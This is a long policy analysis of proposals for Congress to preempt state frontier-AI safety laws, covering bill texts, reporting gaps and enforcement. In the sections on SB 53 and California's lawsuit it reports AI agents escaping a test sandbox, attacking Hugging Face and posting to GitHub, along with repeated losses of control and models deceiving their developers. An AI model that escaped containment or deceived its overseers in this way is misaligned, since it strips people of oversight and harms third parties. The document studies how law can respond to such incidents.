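| Nuclear power | Licensing and inspection of every commercial reactor | Injury suits and economic decisions | Good public safety record, but few new plants |
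| Food labels, 2016 | No enforceable duty for more than five years | Very little over labels | Long gap, probably with little harm to health |
| Chemicals, 2016 | Federal review with a deadline | Older rules, and new ones if EPA is late | Some delay, but states could act again |
| Highly reviewed medical devices | Approval before sale | Few injury suits | Less compensation; effect on safety unclear |
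| Brand-name drugs | Approval before sale | Injury suits over warnings | Continuing legal pressure to update labels |
| Aviation | Approval, licensing and inspection | Injury suits | Very few airline deaths |

When federal law displaces state rules, safety depends most on having an active federal regulator. In mortgage lending, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had authority over national banks but used it less strictly than many states had used theirs. The Federal Aviation Administration had to approve aircraft and could keep unsafe ones out of service. Frontier AI still has no federal regulator with such powers, so displacing state laws now would be more like what happened in mortgage lending than in aviation. A well-funded federal office with binding powers could change that.

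Timing is the easiest condition for Congress to meet. Vermont's law ended before its federal replacement existed, while the chemicals law protected states' existing restrictions and lifted the pause on new ones if EPA missed its deadline. Congress could follow the chemicals law with little added burden on developers, who already have to comply with SB 53.

The evidence for preserving lawsuits is weaker, because none of the studies discussed here isolates their effect on safety. Lawsuits still give injured people a remedy and can reveal what a company knew. But they would be a poor substitute for prevention if an AI catastrophe killed thousands of people, since even a large company might be unable to pay for the harm.

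State enforcement can help when a federal agency neglects its own rules. After 2009, state attorneys general could still sue national banks, but only under laws that had survived preemption. The federal food labeling law, by contrast, sets rules but gives the Agriculture Department no power to fine companies or recall mislabeled products. If state officials could enforce federal AI duties, developers would lose little uniformity, and states could act if the Commerce Department did not.

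## What Congress has tried and what its current bills would do

In 2025 Congress twice declined to block state AI laws. Members of both parties have since drafted bills that would impose federal safety duties on frontier developers. The bills differ most in how much state law they would displace, and none has passed. The FRONTIER Act, which has the most complete text, might leave SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 in force, because its preemption clause covers only "new" obligations. If courts instead read the clause as its sponsors describe it, developers could go a year without a legal duty to publish a safety framework.

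### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI like other technology. The ban came with no federal safety rule. Its supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May.

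Reconciliation bills may contain only provisions that mainly affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money, so a state could keep its laws by refusing the money. At the end of June he and Senator Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years. The deal would also have exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later because she thought it still left children and artists exposed. She then joined Senator Cantwell, a Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1 on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

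The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision because his deal had collapsed and a losing vote would have gained him nothing. Still, the moratorium failed even though its supporters needed only a simple majority, and they lost Blackburn's support over concerns about children and artists rather than catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors later exempted child protection laws from preemption.

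### The defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, using the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Jung quotes Trump's demand that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Most legislation needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the attempt depended on Democrats. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud, while Trump seemed unlikely to soften his opposition to safety laws such as RAISE.

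Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded on 2 December that the defense bill was the wrong place for the measure. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concluded the following June that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

### The four texts compared

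The draft Great American AI Act was the first serious attempt at such a compromise. Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, reported that it ran to 260 pages and did not mention children, because Obernolte wanted to protect them in a separate bill. Under the draft, for three years no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model.

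The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) titles this part "Federalization", and Roll Call reported that Trahan's office used the same word for what would happen to the three frontier laws. Legally, states would lose the power to enforce the duties in those laws, although the word suggests that the duties would continue under federal management. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists all three laws among those the draft could preempt.

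The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The July bill roughly fits that description. The two proposals of 19 November would leave the states with more power than either the June draft or the July bill.

| | Great American AI Act draft, 4 June | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | Trahan's revision, 19 November | SAFE AI Act outline, 19 November |
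|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Trahan | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| Developers covered | Frontier developers above a revenue threshold | All frontier developers, with extra duties for two higher tiers | Awaiting bill text | Frontier developers; no thresholds in the release |
| Main duties | Published frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Transparency and incident reports; frameworks, audits and registration for large developers; licensed assessors for very large ones | Awaiting bill text | Frameworks, incident reports, transparency, outside checks |
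| Enforcer | Commerce Department | Commerce, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Awaiting bill text | Federal government; no agency named in the release |
| Penalties | Superseded in July | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Awaiting bill text | Civil penalties; no amounts in the release |
| State law displaced | Laws specifically regulating model development | "New substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Less protective laws | None |
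| State law saved | Laws on activities at or after deployment | General laws, rules on use, child protection, state purchasing | More protective laws | Stronger protections |
| Ceiling or floor | Ceiling for three years | Ceiling with no expiry date | Floor | Floor |
| Source | Mitchell | U.S. House of Representatives | Targeted News Service | Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs |

### How the July bill would work

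The July bill's basic duties would apply to a developer based on computing power alone. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this closes a loophole in the June draft, whose revenue thresholds would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Under the state acts, a large developer must have more than $500 million of revenue in one year. A company that raised billions from investors but sold little could therefore count as large under the federal bill and avoid most of the state duties.

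Only about five companies would reach the top tier and need a licensed assessor. The assessor would report to the company and Commerce at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it was fixing any problems, and the assessor would then have seven days to say in a signed opinion whether the fixes were adequate. If the assessor decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within a week.

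Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had caught the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue the assessor, because the bill grants immunity except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Assessors' main reason to be careful would therefore be the threat of losing their licenses, which would be weak if Commerce were reluctant to revoke them.

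The bill also limits state enforcement. States can sue a developer if the federal government hasn't, but once the US attorney general sues, no state may bring a new suit over the same violations while that case lasts. If a state has sued first, a federal suit puts the state's case on hold, and it resumes only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore file its own suit, settle for a small sum and probably end the state's case, leaving the state little recourse.

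### What "new substantive obligations" means

Section 9 of the July bill forbids a state to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The bill does not define "new".

The word most naturally refers to obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect. On that reading, all three state acts would stay in force, but the states could not tighten them. California could not shorten its 15-day reporting deadline, New York's new office could not add disclosure rules, and the other 47 states could not pass frontier transparency laws of their own.

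"New" could also mean additional to the federal duties. States could then keep requirements that match the federal ones but would lose any that go further. New York might lose its requirement that developers describe their safety practices "in detail" but keep the basic duty to publish a framework.

The sponsors evidently intended something broader. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office repeats the phrase "new substantive obligations" and describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation also expects the bill to displace state laws immediately. The word "enforce" gives this view some support, because a state that cannot adopt a law will rarely have one to enforce. But drafters often pair the two verbs, and "enforce" would still matter if a state passed a law despite the ban.

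A change from the June draft helps the states. That draft would have stopped them from continuing existing laws "in effect", but in July the sponsors dropped those words and added "new". A state's lawyers would argue that the change was deliberate. Judges would probably give little weight to an early draft, but they would also give little to a summary from one sponsor's office. The change may even have been a mistake, since the July text has others, such as several references to lettered subsections of a definitions section whose paragraphs are numbered. Even so, a court could not easily ignore the word "new" on the ground that the drafters seem to have been in a hurry.

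As the text stands, the states have the better argument, and there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that a court would leave most of their existing duties in force. The odds are closer to even for Illinois's audit requirement, which the state enacted in July 2026 but which developers don't have to meet until January 2028. If Congress passed the bill between those dates, a developer could argue that the obligation was new even though the state law predated the bill.

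Congress could remove the doubt with a one-line change, either deleting "new" or protecting laws already in force on a specified date. Otherwise, a developer could sue as soon as the bill became law, and state officials might hesitate to bring cases until the courts ruled.

### Whistleblowers and other duties the clause may miss

The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would very probably survive on any reading. Section 9 covers disclosures and reports made "by a developer", and an employee who warns the state about a danger is not the developer. A rule against firing that employee is not an audit requirement. The July bill contains no whistleblower section that could conflict with the state rules. California's requirement that large developers send monthly updates to an employee who has raised a concern through the internal channel is less secure. A company might argue that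 such an update is a disclosure about how it manages catastrophic risk.

A state might also be able to keep the duty to follow a safety framework, even if it could no longer make a developer publish one, but this is unclear. Following a framework is conduct, and section 9 lists only disclosure, auditing and reporting. A developer would reply that the ban covers obligations "with respect to" those subjects, a broad phrase, and that SB 53 sets out the duties to write, follow and publish the framework in a single sentence.

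The same omission might leave room for much stricter state laws. Section 9 does not expressly displace a state ban on releasing dangerous models, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting. The bill says emergency orders are the only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, but that limit binds only federal officials. A state could not require a license or certificate before release, because the auditing paragraph covers those. A court might still find that a state ban obstructed the federal scheme, and it could point to the exception for state rules on the use of AI, which applies only if those rules impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's release. Developers would not want a law that removed mild disclosure duties but left them exposed to release bans, so their lobbyists will probably ask Congress to close this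 gap.

In other places the clause reaches further than the sponsors' summary suggests. Its incident-reporting paragraph covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is a frontier model or the incident is catastrophic. The bill also defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless they only deploy it. If a state required the makers of diagnostic software to report dangerous errors to its health department, a court could strike down that rule, even though the bill was supposed to concern catastrophes. The exception for general laws would not protect the rule, because it targets AI developers.

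The sponsors otherwise narrowed the ban considerably between June and July. The June draft would have displaced California's training-data law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The July bill covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk, and California requires the summaries mostly for other reasons, including copyright and privacy.

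States would lose more on false statements. The only developer falsehoods the July bill penalizes are knowing misstatements in a model's transparency report, false information in a large developer's registration statement, and material misrepresentations or omissions in a very large developer's formal response to an outside assessment. The state acts cover materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. If section 9 displaced those provisions, prosecutors would have to use general fraud and consumer protection laws against a false claim in a speech or advertisement.

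### How long developers might face neither state nor federal duties

If section 9 does displace the existing acts, it would do so the day the bill became law, because it has no delayed start, but many of the federal duties would begin later. The table assumes that the president signs the July text on 1 March 2027 and that Commerce meets every deadline.

| State duty | Does section 9 cover it? | When the federal duty would begin | Gap |
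|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | 1 March 2028 | 12 months in California and New York, 2 in Illinois |
| Follow the framework | Disputed | 1 March 2028 | The same, if displaced |
| Transparency report for each new model | Yes | 1 March 2027 | None |
| Report an imminent danger within 24 hours | Yes | 1 March 2027 | None |
| Report other critical safety incidents | Yes | When Commerce opens a reporting channel, due by 28 August 2027 | 6 months |
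| Summarize risks from internal use | Yes | Within three months of a second channel opening, also due by 28 August 2027 | 6 to 9 months |
| Register with the state | Probably | 1 March 2028 | 12 months |
| Hire an independent auditor | Yes | 1 March 2028 | 2 months, in Illinois only |
| Protect whistleblowers | Very probably not | No federal duty | None, because state rules would continue |

The gap for safety frameworks would last a year whether or not Commerce met its deadlines, because the bill itself sets the date when the gap ends. Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If it were late, developers would still have to publish frameworks, though these might lack detail.

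How long the gap in incident reporting lasts depends on the Commerce Department. The bill tells developers to report "through the mechanism" that the department sets up, so a company could argue that it owed no report until the mechanism existed. Commerce would have 180 days to open this channel and another for internal-use summaries, and to complete three sets of regulations with public comment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the June draft authorized $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts, whereas the July bill does little more to create the new office than define it. Even the Agriculture Department, an established agency, missed a two-year deadline for its food labeling rules. But a secure online form takes much less work than a regulation, so the reporting channel would probably open within nine months.

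This second gap matters less than its length suggests, because the state acts mostly require reports of incidents that have already killed or injured someone, and the authorities would usually hear about those anyway. The main loss would be reports of models that deceive their developers, which people outside the company might otherwise never learn about. The year without a framework duty is more serious, because developers could weaken their safety plans without penalty.

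The outside assessments, the bill's most valuable feature, would arrive last. Very large developers would have to hire an assessor within a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to do the work. If Commerce issued that license on 28 August 2027, the companies would have until August 2028 to hire an assessor, and the first reports might not arrive until February 2029. That is close to the fastest schedule possible under the bill. A first report in late 2029 seems more realistic because, as ARI observes, no independent private market for such assurance exists yet. ARI wants the government to do the assessments until one develops. No state requires this kind of assessment, so no existing protection would lapse in the meantime, but the states would have given up authority more than two years before the first report.

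### The lame-duck session

Trahan told reporters in June that she had taken on the project because she thought Congress had to act before the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on 23 July, where it apparently remains.

Republicans control both chambers until 3 January 2027, so this is their last chance to pass preemption on their own terms. Their 53 senators would need seven Democrats to reach 60 votes, and few Democrats have any reason to help when their party will set the agenda within weeks. The defense bill is again the obvious one to attach preemption to. There is perhaps a 3 percent chance that Congress displaces the state frontier laws before January. Every bill still pending then will expire, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters will have to choose between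 the July version and Trahan's revision before reintroducing it.

### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, but the result does not clearly show what voters want done about AI. Smith notes in Lawfare that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Investors still expected consequences for the industry, and technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

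Democrats need at least 51 seats for a Senate majority, because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties. With 51, they would need nine Republican votes to pass most legislation, and one fewer for each extra seat. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

With these numbers, a floor would be hard to pass because it offers most Republicans little of the uniformity they want. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that a floor can attract a Republican from a state that wants its own rules, but finding nine such senators would be much harder.

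A ceiling could win over more Republicans but would divide Democrats. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, praised it for replacing fifty sets of state rules with uniform standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's revision gives up much of that uniformity, so she could lose some of the original Democratic sponsors as well as the Republican ones.

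Democrats might get around a veto by attaching safety duties to a bill that Trump would find hard to reject. In December 2020 he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members of his own party defied him to protect military spending, but both parties had negotiated that bill, and Republicans might refuse to add an AI floor to a future one.

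Forecasters disagree about how much the election changed. In June the Institute for Law & AI thought that the Great American AI Act might not pass soon because members of both parties opposed it. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* quoted J.B. Branch of Public Citizen that month as saying that strong federal safeguards would "likely be impossible to pass in a divided Congress". Smith was more hopeful in December and predicted that the midterms could lead to a federal standard. The earlier forecasts came before the Hugging Face break-in, which gave members of both parties a reason to act, but the threat of a veto remains.

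### Committees and campaign money

The new committee chairs will decide which text gets a hearing. In the House, Energy and Commerce has the strongest claim to jurisdiction. Trahan sits on that committee, but none of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors does, so her version starts with an advantage. Beyer has said his group is working with the committees of jurisdiction.

The Science Committee also received H.R. 9925, but it has less at stake in that bill than in the June draft. The draft would have written CAISI into law, and CAISI belongs to a standards agency that the committee oversees. The July bill does not mention CAISI. It gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce and sends reports on emergency orders to other committees. Members of the Science Committee therefore have a reason to want CAISI's role restored, which could slow the bill down.

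In the Senate, Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. She helped defeat the moratorium but also favors a uniform federal standard, so she could plausibly broker a bill that trades some preemption for real duties. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's rival proposal would complicate that. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a general duty of care for AI developers, and the bill would require frontier developers to report to the Department of Homeland Security, which a different committee oversees.

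Industry money gives members another reason for caution. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. When Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the fund made him its main target and planned to spend many millions of dollars against him. Such a campaign can also frighten legislators it doesn't target. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

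The sponsors also face opposition from some of their constituents. Polls by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposed the June draft, found that 56 percent of Obernolte's constituents and 63 percent of Trahan's were against weakening state laws on catastrophic risk. The group described the bill in its question as an effort to "weaken" those laws, so the true figures are probably lower. Trahan's revision in November moved toward her constituents' position, but Obernolte has not joined it.

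## What each outcome would mean for safety

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but there is little evidence that it has made frontier AI safer. The law did not clearly require OpenAI to report its models' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and the New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. If Congress displaced all three laws, it would at first remove few duties that have mattered in practice. The larger loss for safety would come later, because states could no longer close the gaps that the break-in exposed.

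### How developers have revised their safety frameworks

The best measurements come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected nearly every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. About 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. For eight of the revisions, the company published its own account of the changes. Those accounts omitted 30 percent of the material changes and described another 34 percent only vaguely. For example, Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. It removed the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

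Revisions did not become easier to follow in 2026, even though SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change. Companies omitted or blurred 60 percent of material changes in the three revisions they finished before the law took effect, and 67 percent in the five since. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused. Language models did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand.

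SB 53 may not bind developers to some of the documents in the study. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, reports that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. A developer with two documents can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary one, which it may loosen at any time, and only modest promises in the one that California can enforce. Anthropic listed the changes in four versions of its compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but it withdrew the first three versions, so readers cannot check the list.

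Meta added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision and weakened or removed only 11. SB 53 may be one reason, but Meta's models also became more capable, and Meta is also subject to European rules. xAI, by contrast, weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments in June 2026 and, according to Zhu, published no account of the revision. This seems inconsistent with SB 53's duty to justify material changes, but the statute doesn't define a material change, and xAI may have relied on a separate document.

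### Incidents and enforcement under SB 53

There appears to be no public count of the incidents that developers have reported to California. The act requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized totals every year, starting in 2027.

OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, and adds that the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second point is open to argument, because the exclusion covers a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. A prosecutor would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls, and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

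*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI also wants to close the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company became the first major developer to ask for changes to the act, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover an escape that OpenAI disclosed a day earlier, in which a model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

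Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to write AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). On 18 November, his office announced the next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). His successor will have to decide in January whether to continue. An order to agencies cannot change the act's definition of an incident, which only the legislature can amend.

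The state appears to have brought no public case under SB 53. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reported. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review published shortly before the act took effect, had warned of the problem at the center of this dispute, that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework.

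### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in under laws older and more general than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provisions on public nuisance. Vinyas (2026) summarizes the claims in *Vinyas's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and lists none under SB 53.

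Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that they had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but Bonta did not sue under it, which suggests that his office saw no clear violation of the act. He could still add a claim later.

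OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit singles out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state's account of its own investigation bears most directly on preemption. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta says the company then refused to give details of the full set and answered his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, California still did not know what had happened in most of these cases four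 months after the break-in. A duty to report every serious loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, would have given the state much of this information without a subpoena.

### Whether disclosure laws change much

Skeptics think laws like SB 53 mostly require what companies were already doing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that OpenAI's alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A developer can adopt almost any plan, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the act creates no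 dedicated regulator and does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The act had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Defenders can reply that disclosure works when people act on what is disclosed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Prosecutors can also compare a written promise with what the company did. Bonta's deception claims depend on OpenAI's public assurances about its testing, and a company that no longer had to publish anything could avoid such claims by promising less.

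The skeptics are mostly right about SB 53's first year. Nobody has shown that the act prevented an incident, and there is no sign in Zhu's figures that it made revisions more honest. But several of the skeptics' objections concern features that states could change or have begun to change. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check compliance, which addresses much of ARI's complaint about verification.

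### What would remain without state law

Voluntary policies would remain, but companies have been loosening them. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

Federal reviews of new models under the executive order that followed the Mythos episode are also voluntary, at least officially. A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued the administration for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If officials can in practice stop a release, the reviews protect the public more than purely voluntary ones would. But outsiders cannot tell what standard the officials apply, and a later president could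 end the reviews without asking Congress. A review just before release would also come too late to prevent an escape like the one in July, which involved a model OpenAI was still testing.

The FTC can seek an order against a developer that deceives consumers, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It also has no general rule requiring developers to report escapes. Like Bonta, the FTC needs developers to have made promises that it can enforce, so ending the states' publication duties would also weaken federal enforcement.

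Lawsuits could do more. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, and several states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Vinyas notes that some of the state suits ask judges to halt new models until third parties have verified the safeguards. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports a private suit with a similar aim against five companies. Such cases can take years, and a developer may release several models before a verdict unless a judge grants a preliminary injunction.

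OpenAI is also bound by an agreement separate from SB 53, which it signed when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement contains security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Other developers have no such agreement with the state.

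The European Union has the most substantial backstop. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Most large American developers have signed a code of practice that spells out these duties, although Meta refused. Zhu explains that the code requires a developer to send the office every update to its safety framework within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The code also calls for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's sale in Europe.

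The EU's rules would keep many American developers writing frameworks even if every state law disappeared. They would do less to inform Americans about incidents, because the AI Office has no duty to share a confidential report with California or the public. It is also unclear how far the rules apply to a model that a company is testing in San Francisco and has not offered in Europe. The Commission could keep such a model off the European market but probably could not order the company to stop testing it.

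### One escape under five outcomes

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model escapes, steals credentials and copies data from another company's servers. The developer finds out on 1 June 2027, when the victim calls.

The table compares what American law would require under five outcomes if the attack hurt nobody and if it disrupted a hospital and injured a patient. For the late federal ceiling, the table assumes that the president signed the July text of the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027 and that courts read it as displacing the existing state acts. The floor has the same federal duties and dates. These comparisons are inferences from the wording of laws and bills, since nobody has measured how quickly officials learn of such incidents under different rules.

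| Outcome | Who must be told if nobody is hurt | Who must be told if a patient is injured | Who can investigate | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws stand | Nobody, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk | New York and Illinois by 4 June; California by 16 June | State attorneys general, FTC, FBI | A court, under general law |
| State laws stand but states rarely enforce them | The same on paper | The same on paper | The same officials, but states seldom do | A court, under general law |
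| Ceiling with no federal duties | Nobody | Nobody | FTC, FBI, and states under general law | A court, if a claim under general law survives |
| Ceiling with late federal duties | Nobody until Commerce opens its reporting channel, due by 28 August; then Commerce within 72 hours | The same, unless more deaths or serious injuries are imminent | Commerce, US attorney general, FTC, FBI, and states that opt in | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent; otherwise a court |
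| Federal floor | As where state laws stand, until the federal channel opens; then Commerce within 72 hours | New York and Illinois by 4 June; California by 16 June; Commerce too once its channel opens | All of these officials | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent; otherwise a court |

If nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to notify anyone on 1 June under any of the five outcomes. The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face because the company detected it and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. A victim with weaker security might have missed the attack, and then only the developer would have known about it.

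The state laws would still help in other ways. An attorney general could ask whether the developer had followed its published framework when it set up the test, and an employee in California or Illinois could warn the state without losing legal protection. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that California must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so the patient could file a report. Because the patient was injured, the developer would have to report the incident too.

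Weak enforcement would matter most where the developer had to make a judgment. Its lawyers would have to decide whether the model had "deceived" the company, and they would be more likely to decide it had not if no state had ever penalized anyone. Whistleblower protection would weaken less, because a California employee who faced retaliation could sue without waiting for the attorney general to act.

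If Congress set a ceiling but imposed no federal duties, even the patient's injury would not trigger a report. State prosecutors would have to rely on general laws, as Bonta does now. The White House proposal would preserve those laws but forbid states to regulate AI development. A developer would argue that an injunction against its testing methods amounted to state regulation of development, and some judges might agree. A carelessly written preemption clause could therefore endanger the suit against OpenAI as well as SB 53.

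A federal ceiling whose duties started late would be worse for safety than the state laws on 1 June. Three months later it would be better, because the developer would by then have to report even an escape that hurt nobody.

The commerce secretary's power to halt a model would not depend on the reporting channel. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. But the secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of catastrophe. Copying files from one company would fall far short of that, so the secretary would have to argue that a model capable of doing so might soon do something much worse.

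A federal floor would avoid the gap, but it would require several filings during an emergency. It would also let states improve their own laws. If California adopted OpenAI's amendment in its 2027 session, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, a few months after the federal channel was due to open. The Commerce Department would therefore close the reporting gap before California could, if it opened the channel on time. If it was late, or interpreted "loss of control" narrowly, California's rule would become the main protection.

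Under the July bill, California probably could not adopt that amendment. Even if the bill is read to leave SB 53 in force, a duty to report incidents during testing would be a "new substantive obligation." SB 53 would keep a gap that its author has called a mistake and that OpenAI wants closed, unless Congress allowed the state to close it.
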